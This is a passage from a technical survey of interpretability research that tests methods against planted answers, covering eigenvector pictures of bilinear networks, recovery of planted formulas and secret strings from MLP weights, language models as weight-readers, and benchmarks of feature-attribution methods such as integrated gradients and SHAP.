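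Pearce and colleagues judged these pictures by eye on natural digits, which have no planted answer. A picture that looks like a 3 doesn't necessarily describe the network better than one with bright specks at the edge. In the earlier paper, the leading eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to three images of a 4. A negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels this response, so the first picture is misleading without the second.

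### Checks that don't rely on appearance

Pearce and colleagues also compared the leading eigenvectors across training runs with different starting weights. The eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they did not just reflect the random initialization. Keeping only a few leading eigenvectors for each digit barely reduced accuracy on ordinary test images.

A stronger check used the weights to predict how to fool the network. From the eigenvectors, the researchers calculated a fixed mask that, when added to an image, should make the network classify the image as a 3. The mask lowered accuracy more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled. For a network trained without noise, it worked even when restricted to edge pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images. The specks at the edge were therefore a real part of the function, although they had little effect on ordinary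 digits, and removing them from the picture would hide a weakness of the network.

One of their experiments did have a planted answer. They trained a bilinear network on a version of Casper's image challenge, in which the label is true if an image is similar to one particular handwritten 1 or to its negative. The network had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the planted digit and was enough to perform the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit quirks of the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

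The method succeeds here, but the rule suits it unusually well. A squared dot product is large for both a template and its negative, so one eigenvector can represent almost the whole rule. The network also needed biases to learn a suitable threshold, and the method handles these by adding a constant input of 1. Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvector with the target by eye and reported no recovery score. The next section covers bilinear networks trained on planted strings, which test a different kind of rule.

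The method does not apply directly to the ReLU network in Casper's original challenge. Belrose and Rigg partly solve this by approximating a trained ReLU network with a quadratic function and drawing that function's eigenvectors. For an MLP with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variation in the outputs. The eigenvector pictures for the digit 3 emerged from noise during training, were clearest after roughly 4,000 to 16,000 steps, and later developed artefacts as the network overfitted.

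They also tested the simpler linear approximation by removing its most important directions from the images. Removing four directions brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. This shows that the network needs those directions. But the remaining few percent of the variation could contain a planted rule that affects only a few inputs, so a researcher would have to check the approximation on those inputs before trusting its pictures.

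## Recovering planted formulas and strings from weight matrices

Weights on pixel inputs can be readable when displayed as an image, because pixels have positions. The inputs of a Boolean formula have no positions, so a method that recovers a planted formula has to use numerical relationships between the weights.

### Shared codes in a 16-input network

Adler and colleagues planted a formula like the earlier eight-pair rule, an OR of eight two-input ANDs, called clauses. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 16 neurons on 30,000 examples, then tried to work out from its weights which inputs were paired. Counting active inputs doesn't require weights that distinguish an input's partner from other inputs, so finding the pairs in the weights is evidence that the network learned more than the counting shortcut.

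In the trained network, each clause uses several neurons, and each neuron is used for several clauses. Eight neurons would have been enough if each clause had its own, as in the first AND example.

Adler and colleagues look mainly at the signs of the first-layer weights. The signs in an input's column form its code. The two inputs of a clause have the same code in the rows of neurons with positive output weights. Adler and colleagues call this shared code a feature channel, and their theory feature channel coding.

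Clauses can share neurons when the inputs of each clause share a code, meaning that they have the same weights into those neurons. In a small example, four neurons have positive output weights. Both inputs of clause A have the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) into these neurons, and both inputs of clause B have (1, −1, 1, −1). If both inputs of A are on, the sums are (2, 2, −2, −2), and ReLU leaves a total of 4. If one input of A and one of B are on, the sums are (2, 0, 0, −2), and the total is 2. A complete clause therefore gives twice the signal of one input from each clause, even though A and B both use the first neuron.

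Neurons with negative output weights instead have a positive weight on one input of a clause and a negative weight on its partner. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 1 when x₁ is on and x₂ is off, and 0 otherwise, so its negative output weight lowers the network's output only in the first case. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes these neurons as a correction for spurious activity from inputs whose clause is not satisfied.

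The codes stand out in a coloured plot of the matrix only because Adler and colleagues sorted the columns by the planted formula, which puts partners next to each other. Such a plot can make random weights look meaningful too. Two random weights have the same sign half the time, so with 16 neurons and eight clauses, about 64 of the 128 places to check would match the theory by chance. It would be fairer to show the same plot for an untrained network, or for the trained network with its columns sorted by a wrong formula.

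### The column-correlation algorithm

Adler and colleagues also give a recovery algorithm that doesn't need the planted answer. It replaces every first-layer weight with its absolute value, computes the correlation between every pair of columns, and matches each column with the one it correlates with most.

The matrix below comes from a network built by hand for the formula (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₄). The network has five hidden neurons and no biases.

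| Neuron | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −½ |

The output is the number of complete pairs. If x₁ and x₃ are on, neuron 1 contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing. If x₁ and x₂ are on, neuron 1 still contributes 1, but neurons 2 and 4 each subtract ½, so the output is 0.

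In absolute values, the columns for x₁ and x₃ are both (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), so their correlation is 1. The columns for x₂ and x₄ are both (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The correlation between columns from different pairs is −0.67. The algorithm therefore correctly pairs x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄.

The algorithm needs the absolute values to pair x₁ with x₃. With the signs left in, the correlation between x₁ and x₃ is −0.43, because their weights have opposite signs in neurons 2 and 3. The correlation of x₁ with x₂ or x₄ is 0.29, so the algorithm would wrongly choose one of them. With absolute values, neurons where the weights of x₁ and x₃ have the same sign and neurons where they have opposite signs both count as evidence for the pair.

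Trained weights are messier, so partners will not match exactly. In a network with 16 hidden neurons, the correlation between two unrelated columns has a standard deviation of about 0.26. Each input has 14 wrong partners, and the highest correlation among 14 unrelated columns is typically about 0.44. A true partner with a correlation of 0.9 will nearly always rank first, but one with 0.4 will often rank below a wrong input. Adding neurons weakens chance matches, provided the codes extend over the new neurons too.

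Adler and colleagues plotted the algorithm's success against the size of the training set, with ten formulas at each setting. Training-set size matters because the weights start out random and training has to create the codes. Ten formulas give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70%. Still, recovering even one formula completely is far beyond what chance would produce.

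The algorithm doesn't use the answer, but it assumes that every clause has two inputs and that no input belongs to two clauses. This assumption makes some failures visible without an answer key. For example, if the algorithm picks x₃ as the partner of x₁ but x₂ as the partner of x₃, the result is not a valid set of pairs.

A correct list of pairs does not determine the rule within each pair. Suppose the network had learned (x₁ XOR x₃) OR (x₂ XOR x₄), where XOR is exclusive-or. It could use neurons 2 to 5 from the table with positive output weights and leave out neuron 1. The absolute columns would still match within each pair, so the algorithm would return the same pairs. A researcher has to look at the signs and the output weights to distinguish the two formulas.

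An algorithm that reads only the weights can't find the pairs directly in the data, but the data can still affect the weights in misleading ways. If a generator makes partners appear together more often than other inputs, as some repairs of the counting shortcut do, training may give their columns similar weights for that reason alone. Training networks on shuffled labels from the same generator would reveal this effect.

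### A clause that remains in the weights

Kodama and colleagues provide an unusual test of whether structure in the weights reflects what a network does. They trained networks on formulas of this kind and then used several methods to make the networks forget one clause. They tuned the methods so that the network would detect no examples of that clause but still recognise the others.

One method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the examples to be forgotten. Afterwards, the weights for the forgotten clause had barely changed direction. Their average cosine distance from the original weights, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones, was 0.000 in the positive neurons and 0.002 in the negative ones. An algorithm that compares columns would almost certainly still report the clause, which would match the planted formula but not the network's outputs. The outputs could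 have changed because of a change in a bias or in the size of the weights, which cosine distance does not measure.

The clause was also easy to restore. When trained further on only the other clauses, 46% of the networks could again detect at least 80% of the forgotten clause's examples within 60 passes through the data. This suggests that the remaining weights helped the networks recover the clause.

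A different method trained a new network to imitate the old one without examples of the forgotten clause. In the new network, the cosine distances were 1.01 and 0.99, and training on the other clauses never restored the missing one. The two networks give the same answers on the forgotten clause, but only the first still has the clause in its weights. So whether a report of the clause counts as a success depends on whether the interpretability method should describe the network's current outputs or the structure in its weights.

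### Longer clauses and crowded neurons

Adler and colleagues extended the analysis to clauses with four inputs. In the positive neurons, a clause typically has four positive weights. With weights of 1 and a bias of −3, a positive neuron computes the AND exactly, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) is 1 only when all four inputs are on. In the negative neurons, a clause usually has one positive weight and three negative ones.

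A neuron with weights (1, −1, −1, −1) is active when x₁ is on and the other inputs in its clause are off. It outputs 0 when three of the four inputs are on, so it doesn't help reject these near misses. The positive neurons have to do that by distinguishing a sum of 3 from a sum of 4.

This becomes difficult when clauses share a neuron. Suppose a positive neuron has a weight of 1 on each of the eight inputs of two four-input clauses. A true example that completes one clause, with no other inputs on, gives a sum of 4, while a false example with three inputs on from each clause gives 6. No bias can make this neuron respond to the true example and ignore the false one. The network needs other neurons that carry only one of the two clauses, or negative neurons that cancel the excess.

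As the number of clauses grows, more of them must share each neuron, and the network eventually starts to make errors. Adler and colleagues attribute these errors to interference between the codes. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a later version of the work, presents the codes as a way to quantify how many features a network of a given size can compute with low error.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, watched codes for four-input clauses form during training. Some places in the random initial weights were already close to a useful code. Training strengthened some of these and rejected others, with rejections concentrated in crowded neurons. In one run, a code moved to a different neuron, apparently because its original neuron would otherwise have carried four positive codes.

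The starting weights contain many apparent codes by chance. Four random signs are all positive one time in 16, and exactly one is positive one time in four. In a network with eight positive neurons, eight negative neurons and eight clauses, about 4 of the 64 pairs of a positive neuron and a clause would have the expected signs before training, as would about 16 of the 64 pairs of a negative neuron and a clause. Bebchuk and Shavit can also require each weight to exceed a minimum size, which makes chance matches rarer.

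They also found that the same formula can have very different codes. In their main example, a fully trained network was 97.8% accurate. They kept only the largest 25% of its first-layer weights, returned these to their starting values, and trained them again. The new network reached 96.3% accuracy with a different collection of codes. The planted clauses are therefore a better answer key than a list of which neuron carries which clause, because the clauses are the same for both networks, while such a list would fit only one.

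### Pixels, embeddings and further layers

Adler and colleagues also analysed a one-dimensional vision task, in which the image is a single row of pixels. Visual patterns can easily break the pairing algorithm's assumptions because neighbouring patterns share pixels. If the planted rule is that any two neighbouring pixels are both on, x₂ appears in (x₁ AND x₂) and (x₂ AND x₃), so it has two correct partners, but the algorithm returns only one. An algorithm for such rules would have to find overlapping groups of columns.

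Another complication arises when a network mixes the inputs before the hidden layer. Adler and colleagues studied networks with an embedding, a matrix C₀ that turns the input x into C₀x. The hidden layer then applies its weights W₁ to the mixed values. The effective weights on the original inputs are the product

C₁ = W₁C₀

Suppose an embedding C₀ turns x₁ and x₂ into their sum and difference, so its rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A hidden neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ needs weights of (1, 0), and one that computes x₁ − x₂ needs (0, 1). The columns of W₁ look unrelated, although the two inputs form a pair. Multiplying W₁ by C₀ gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the columns agree in absolute value. In Bebchuk and Shavit's example, neither W₁ nor C₀ has visible structure, but the codes are clearly visible in their product.

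In the planted test, the researcher can read C₀ from the first layer. In a larger network, the researcher must instead find the directions in which an earlier layer represents its features, which is often the hardest part of the problem. Bebchuk and Shavit suggest that the directions found by a sparse autoencoder could be used for this.

Adler and colleagues also considered networks with several outputs, but left deeper networks as an open problem. With one hidden layer, a neuron's effect on the output depends on a single output weight, so positive and negative neurons are easy to tell apart. A first-layer neuron may have no fixed sign in a network with two hidden layers, because it can raise the output through one neuron in the next layer and lower it through another.

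### Networks that memorise secret strings

A 2026 experiment tested recovery in deeper networks with a different planted rule. The experimenters chose 16 secret binary strings and trained MLPs to give a high output for those strings and a low output for all others.

This rule is also an OR of ANDs, but with much longer clauses. For example, the string 1011 corresponds to the clause x₁ AND (NOT x₂) AND x₃ AND x₄. A neuron with weights (1, −1, 1, 1) and a bias of −2 gives 1 for this string and 0 for every other. Every clause contains every input, so the columns don't form separate groups. The information is in the rows instead, and the signs of this neuron's weights give the string, with plus for 1 and minus for 0.

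The networks had one, two or three hidden layers and four types of neuron. The types were ReLU neurons, the bilinear neurons described earlier, neurons that square the result of a ReLU (ReLU²), and neurons that multiply one weighted sum by a smooth gate computed from another (SwiGLU). Every network had the same number of adjustable parameters, so deeper ones had fewer neurons per layer.

There were two training regimes. In the balanced regime, half the examples in each batch were exact secrets and half were random strings. In the near-miss regime, half were random strings and half were secrets in which the generator flipped each bit with a fixed probability. A string was labeled positive only if its final version was a secret, so most of the altered strings were negatives that closely resembled positives.

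A network trained on near misses has to distinguish a secret from a string one bit away. A balanced network rarely has to, because a random string of 28 bits agrees with any particular secret on 14 bits on average. The balanced network can therefore do well by giving higher outputs to strings that resemble a secret.

Before trying to recover the strings, the experimenters ran every possible input through the networks and counted the wrong strings that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring secret. With near misses, the average count was 0 for every type and depth except the one-layer bilinear networks, where it was 3.75. With balanced training, it never exceeded 5. There are about 268 million 28-bit strings, so the networks had memorised the secrets almost perfectly, and poor training does not explain why a method failed to recover them.

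The experimenters then used several search methods, which alter a string to raise the network's output. Some searches began with random strings, and others with candidates read from the weights. The recovery score is how many of the 16 secrets appeared among the results. False positives don't lower the score, but the experimenters point out that keeping only the 16 candidates with the highest network outputs would remove nearly all of them. The table gives the average score of the best method for each network.

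| Neuron type | Balanced, 1 layer | Balanced, 2 layers | Balanced, 3 layers | Near-miss, 1 layer | Near-miss, 2 layers | Near-miss, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 4.25 | 2.0 |
| ReLU² | 16.0 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12.0 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16.0 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Balanced training left at least 9.5 of the 16 secrets recoverable in every case. Near misses made little or no difference to recovery with one hidden layer, but reduced it drastically with two or three. For ReLU networks, the score fell from 16 to 4.25 and then to 2.0.

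Choosing the best method for each network makes these scores somewhat optimistic, since someone who didn't know the secrets would have to choose without checking the results against them. The scores are all multiples of 0.25, so they are probably averages over only four networks, and small differences between them mean little.

The search budget was enough to try about 2% of the possible strings. Testing random strings with the same budget would find about 0.3 secrets on average, so the scores of 0.25 and 0.5 are no better than chance. The experimenters summarize recovery from three-layer near-miss networks as about 0 of 16. That is fair for three of the four neuron types, but the table lists 2.0 for ReLU. They also describe recovery beyond one layer as close to random sampling, which doesn't fit the scores of about 4 for ReLU and ReLU² at two layers.

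A one-layer bilinear network computes a quadratic form, like those in the previous section. With 28 inputs, its symmetric matrix Q has only 406 distinct entries, however many neurons the layer contains. This limit may explain why these were the only one-layer networks with memorisation errors. The search methods did not use the eigenvectors of Q, so their scores don't measure how well an eigenvector analysis would recover the strings.

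A high search score also does not show that the secrets can be read from the weights, because searching requires running the network on many inputs and following its outputs. When the experimenters only read candidate strings from the neurons, they recovered about five secrets from one-layer networks and at most 0.5 from deeper ones. Nearly all the strings they could read this way came from the first layer. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers, as if there were no nonlinear functions between them, recovered no secrets.

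### Training a model to read weights

The experimenters also trained a 16-layer transformer to recover the secrets from an MLP's weights. It received the weights as one token per neuron and produced a probability distribution over strings. Training raised the probability it assigned to the known secrets.

Such a model needs many solved examples, which are easy to produce when the researcher plants the answers. The experimenters trained separate readers for three kinds of MLP, on 51,200, 19,200 and 7,680 networks. They also trained each reader on equivalent versions of each network, with the neurons reordered or their weights rescaled, to keep it from relying on irrelevant details.

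They tested each reader on networks it had not seen in training. The table gives the average number of secrets among each reader's 16 or 1,024 most probable strings, next to two baselines that use the signs of the neurons' weights. All scores are out of 16.

| Networks | Reader, top 16 | Reader, top 1,024 | Reading neurons | Reading neurons, then searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, one layer | 7.17 | 10.47 | 2.17 | 15.74 |
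| 34 bits, three layers | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 64 bits, three layers | 1.82 | 3.28 | 1.51 | 1.68 |

On one-layer networks, the trained reader found far more secrets than a direct reading of the neurons, so it must have combined information from several weights or neurons more usefully. But a search that started from the neurons found nearly all the secrets, so the trained reader wasn't needed to recover them.

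The reader beat both baselines only on the 64-bit networks. The summary emphasises the comparison with other search methods, which recovered about 0 secrets there, but reading the neurons directly is a more informative baseline. That recovered 1.51 secrets, so the reader added only 0.31 with 16 candidates. The reader did better with 1,024 candidates, still a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible strings.

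The average was 1.82, but some secrets were much easier to read than others in the same network. In a typical 64-bit network, the reader gave the easiest secret a probability of about 1 in 5,000 and the hardest about 1 in 10¹⁷, not far above the 1 in 10¹⁹ of a uniform guess.

The reader almost completely failed on the 34-bit networks. Its recovery kept improving on the networks it was trained on but fell on new ones, which is a sign of memorisation. Its best score at 1,024 candidates differs slightly between the text and the table (about 0.06 in one and 0.04 in the other), but both values are below the search baseline.

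The 64-bit strings were easier to read than the 34-bit ones, but their networks also had 128 neurons per layer instead of 64 and trained for twice as many steps, with extra weight on the positive examples. Any of these differences could have made the neurons more legible, so the comparison doesn't show that longer strings are easier to read.

### Language models as weight-readers

Some researchers give the weights to a general-purpose language model instead of training a special reader. This makes null controls especially important, because a language model can guess the answer using information about common datasets from its training.

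Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image networks as text, without letting it run the networks. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, Claude correctly named the dataset and found hidden neurons that separate vehicles from animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs. Claude still grouped the vehicle outputs together, but it named them all incorrectly because it used the class names for those positions in the usual order.

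When Ahmed scrambled the values within each array of weights, the model still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, so the correct name was weak evidence that it had interpreted the weights. Its grouping of outputs is better evidence, because it still grouped the vehicles together after their positions changed. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) includes a simpler control that withholds all the weight values. Any success without them must come from the prompt or the model's prior knowledge.

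*Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) compared a language model with simple statistics on a planted-feature test. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 51 unnamed inputs, one of which leaked the answer. The language model had to identify this input from the weights and edit them to remove its effect. One baseline chose the input whose first-layer column had the largest Euclidean norm, and found the leak in 4 of 11 networks. Another multiplied the three weight matrices together, ignoring the ReLUs, and chose the input with the largest resulting weight, which found the leak in 6 of 11. The language model did not beat this second baseline. Random guessing would find about 0.2 leaks on average across the 11 networks.

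Ahmed notes that systems trained for the purpose have done much better on some tasks. Weight Oracles, language models trained to read weights and assisted by ordinary code, simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases. But predicting a network's output for a given input is easier to check, and may be easier to do, than finding an input that produces a high output.

### Depth, rules and negatives

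The string experiment isolates the effect of the training regime better than any other effect, because the experimenters compared both regimes at every depth and with every type of neuron. For ReLU networks, moving from one layer to three reduced the number of secrets recovered by 1.5 with balanced training. Switching from balanced training to near misses did not reduce it at one layer, but making both changes reduced it by 14. The difficulty therefore comes from combining depth with near misses.

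Even this comparison changes more than one variable. The near-miss regime also makes exact secrets rarer. If each of 28 bits flips with a probability of 1/14, for example, only about one altered string in eight is still a secret, so positives make up about 6% of all examples instead of 50%. The experimenters also kept the number of parameters fixed, so deeper networks have narrower layers. Each neuron in a three-layer network may therefore have to encode more strings, which could make them harder to recover regardless of depth.

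These results are even harder to compare with those of Adler and colleagues. Their two-input clauses share no inputs, and their network has a single hidden layer, so the matching columns are visible in the weights. Every clause for a secret string uses all the inputs, and the best recovery methods search over inputs instead of comparing weights. Because the rule, network and method all differ, the success of column correlation and the failures on deep string networks do not show which rules are easier to recover.

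In the leaked-input test, multiplying the matrices of a network with two hidden layers located a single influential input in 6 of 11 cases, but the same kind of product recovered no complete strings from three-layer networks. This may be because a product that ignores the nonlinear functions can preserve the strong influence of one input while losing the exact combination that a string requires. However, the networks also differed in size and training.

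Near-miss negatives alone do not seem to prevent recovery from a single hidden layer. All 16 strings were recovered from the one-layer ReLU networks, and the codes were still visible when Adler and colleagues used near-miss negatives for their four-input clauses. A more decisive experiment would train the eight-pair formula at depths of one, two and three, with the same number of neurons in every layer and the same proportion of positives. Running it with ordinary negatives and again with near misses would show whether depth prevents recovery of even a short formula.

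## Testing attribution methods against planted features

Weights become harder to read with every added layer. Attribution methods use the network's outputs and gradients instead, so a researcher can run them on a network of any depth. Several common formulas score an input's contribution to one output, and they can disagree even about a single neuron.

### Four formulas applied to one neuron

Let f be the network's output and x the example we want to explain. Gradient saliency scores input i by how quickly the output changes when that input changes:

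∂f/∂xᵢ

Input times gradient multiplies this slope by the input's value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients also needs a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to x, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The Shapley value, described earlier, averages the effect of revealing input i over all n! possible orders:

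φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here S_R is the set of inputs that come before i in the order R, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only the inputs in S. The simplest version of v sets the unknown inputs to their baseline values. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate Shapley values.

Take the neuron ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1). It outputs 2 when both inputs are 1, 1 when only x₁ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs interact, because turning on x₂ makes a difference only if x₁ is on. For the example (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are:

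| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the neuron is off for the first third and has slopes of 2 in x₁ and 1 in x₂ for the rest, so integrated gradients gives two thirds of each slope. Shapley values average each input's contribution over both orders of revealing the inputs. Revealing x₁ first adds 1 and x₂ then adds another 1, while revealing x₂ first adds nothing and x₁ then adds 2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Input times gradient lacks this property, and here its attributions add up to 3 although the output is 2.

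The function x₁ + x₁x₂ gives the same outputs as the neuron on all four binary inputs, but its integrated gradients are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Integrated gradients dep
end on how the function behaves between the binary inputs, where the network may have had no training examples. A planted Boolean rule therefore doesn't determine the correct integrated gradients.

The scores also depend on the baseline. For the example (1, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give x₂ a score of 0 if the baseline is (0, 0), because x₂ is already at its baseline value. With a baseline of (½, ½), both give x₂ a score of −0.5, because the output is lower with x₂ off than with it half on. Both scores are right, since each compares x₂ with a different baseline value.

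An input can have a score of 0 even when the output is sensitive to it. If a model has only one input, completeness requires its score to equal f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. For f(x) = x² − x, the score at x = 1 with a baseline of 0 is therefore 0, although the slope there is 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that, for complete and linear methods, infinitely many pairs of models share an attribution but respond in arbitrarily different ways when the input changes.

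Because attribution formulas measure different things, many benchmarks check only whether the relevant inputs get the highest scores. Methods can still fail this more lenient test for reasons unrelated to their formulas.

### Relevant variables among up to 2,048 candidates

Passemiers and colleagues tested ten attribution methods and ten other ways of selecting variables. They applied all the attribution methods to an MLP with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They used the RING dataset described earlier, XOR, a combination of the two with four relevant variables, and a version of that combination that adds a noisy sum and has six relevant variables. They averaged the absolute attributions over held-out examples and counted how many of the p relevant variables ranked in the top p.

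The table gives averages over all dataset sizes, from no distractors up to 2,048 variables in total. The values in the random rankings column are calculated from those sizes, and they are fairly high because any ranking scores 100% when there are no distractors.

| Dataset | Relevant variables | Random ranking | Ten attribution methods | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RING | 2 | 18% | 24–27% | 100% |
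| XOR | 2 | 18% | 52–55% | 55% |
| RING and XOR | 4 | 20% | 33–36% | 89% |
| RING, XOR and sum | 6 | 25% | 55–56% | 85% |

The attribution methods did little better than chance on RING, as expected given the networks' poor accuracy there. The ten methods use very different calculations, yet their scores on any one dataset in the table differ by at most 3.3 percentage points. This also suggests that the network they shared was the main problem. Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge that their networks probably underfitted or overfitted in some settings.

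A fifth dataset had seven variables that caused the label and many others that were only correlated with it. The attribution methods found 14% to 19% of the causes. But a network can predict the label from the correlated variables, so even a faithful method might score low.

### Forcing a network to use a planted cue

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) made it almost impossible for an accurate network to ignore the planted feature. They took photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse and replaced the labels with coin flips, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the new labels. They then altered every positively labeled photograph with a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. A network can exceed 50% accuracy on new photographs only by detecting the alteration.

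This design avoids a flaw in an earlier benchmark, in which each class of animal always appeared on its own background. That benchmark counted the background as the correct answer, but a network trained on its images was accurate when shown either the animal or the background alone.

The score was the share of the total absolute attribution that fell inside the altered region:

Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

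The region also counts in unaltered photographs, because the absence of a watermark is evidence for the negative class. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, a standard type for images, and 70% of them reached over 95% accuracy. The five methods should have scored close to 100% on these networks, but none did so consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map with the same value everywhere would have scored 40%.

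Attribution methods often did better when a watermark was present than when it was absent. A network probably detects the watermark and otherwise gives the negative answer by default, so without a watermark there is nothing for an attribution map to highlight.

In another experiment, they kept each original label with probability r instead of flipping a coin, so a network could be right at most a fraction r of the time without the cue. Suppose a network is always right when it has the cue. Revealing the cue first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and revealing it after the rest of the photograph raises accuracy from at most r to 1. The cue's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, which is at least (1.5 − r)/2. The total gain is 0.5, so the cue should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70% when r = 0.8. Although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, its scores followed this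 pattern only for watermarks and not for the other alterations.

The expected score of nearly 100% is questionable for some of the alterations. A network can detect that a patch is unusually bright by comparing it with the rest of the photograph. The pixels outside the patch don't predict the label, but they help the network detect the patch, so a faithful map should assign them some of the attribution. This objection applies less to a watermark, which a network can detect by its shape.

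### Tetromino images with correlated noise

Clark and colleagues designed *XAI-TRIS*, the tetromino benchmark described earlier, to include such helpful but uninformative pixels. They tested 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier, an MLP and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. One score is the share of attribution that falls inside the mask, as in the bird experiment. Another measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the mask.

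Unlike in the study by Passemiers and colleagues, poor training can't explain low scores here. On blurred noise, the MLP was 100% accurate at telling T from L in fixed positions, 99.5% accurate when the shapes moved and rotated, and 100% accurate on the exclusive-or task. Yet most attribution methods scored lower on blurred noise than on independent noise. With blurred noise, a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the network, beat nearly every method on both the moving shapes and the exclusive-or task.

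The filter does well because the shapes have fairly sharp edges and the blurred background has none. Its success is a reason for caution about the benchmark as well as the methods, since a map can match the mask without containing any information about the network. Similarly, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came first on the exclusive-or task because they tend to reproduce both shapes, and every exclusive-or mask contains both. These two methods did worse when the shapes moved.

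The lower scores on blurred noise have two possible causes. A method may highlight background pixels that the network ignores, or it may correctly highlight background pixels that the network uses to cancel noise. Scoring against the mask treats both as errors.

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested whether correlation between pixels caused the drop in scores. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes correlations between variables. They applied five whitening or related transformations to 8-by-8 versions of the images and trained new networks on the results. Three of the five brought average scores almost back to the level for independent noise, although the improvement varied between methods and networks. Correlation therefore seems to cause most of the drop. But each whitened pixel is a mixture of original pixels,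 so its score can hide the network's use of the background.

### Watermarks that networks did and did not need

If attributions reflect what a network learned, a feature's attributions should differ between a network trained on data where the feature is informative and one trained on data where it is useless. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with three training sets of cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, and in the third, none did.

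The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was no longer informative. But all five attribution methods gave the watermark high scores no matter which set a network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the watermarked area's relative importance, while the training set explained at most 3%.

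Some of the credit may have been deserved. The networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse on images that had them (87% instead of 90% when half the images were marked), so the watermark must have affected their outputs. Stronger evidence of a problem is that the watermark got much less credit when the images stored bright pixels as low values instead of high ones. This is probably because methods such as integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline. With a baseline of 0, a bright pixel gets a larger multiplier when it is stored as a high value, although the image contains the same information either way.

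### A controlled MLP benchmark from 2026

In May 2026, Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, published a more controlled test on tabular data. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, 20 inputs and three classes, and an MLP with four hidden layers learned to predict the class. The generator computed a score for each class, added noise, and chose the class with the highest score. The linear task used weighted sums of five inputs. The "sparse" task combined five inputs in sines, squares and products. The interaction task used six inputs, with the class scores

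x₁x₂ + x₃,  x₄x₅ + x₆,  x₁x₄ + x₂x₅

The benchmark has a reference attribution for every example, not just a list of relevant inputs. On the linear task, input j gets |W_cj(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)|, where W_cj is the input's weight in the score for class c and x̄ⱼ is the input's average. On the other tasks, Katakam moved each input up and down by 0.0001, estimated the slope of the generator's score function from the change, and multiplied the slope by the input. On every task, the scores are then scaled to add up to 1. The reference is therefore input times gradient for the planted function and doesn't depend on the trained network.

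Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, is a variant of input times gradient. It first averages the products of gradients over the n training examples:

M = (1/n) · Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i. It discards every eigenvector of M whose eigenvalue is less than 1% of the largest, and multiplies each new gradient by what remains of M. This favours directions that affect the output across many examples.

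The table gives the rank correlation with the reference and the share of attribution that went to distractors. Both are averages over four runs and cover only the test examples that the network classified correctly.

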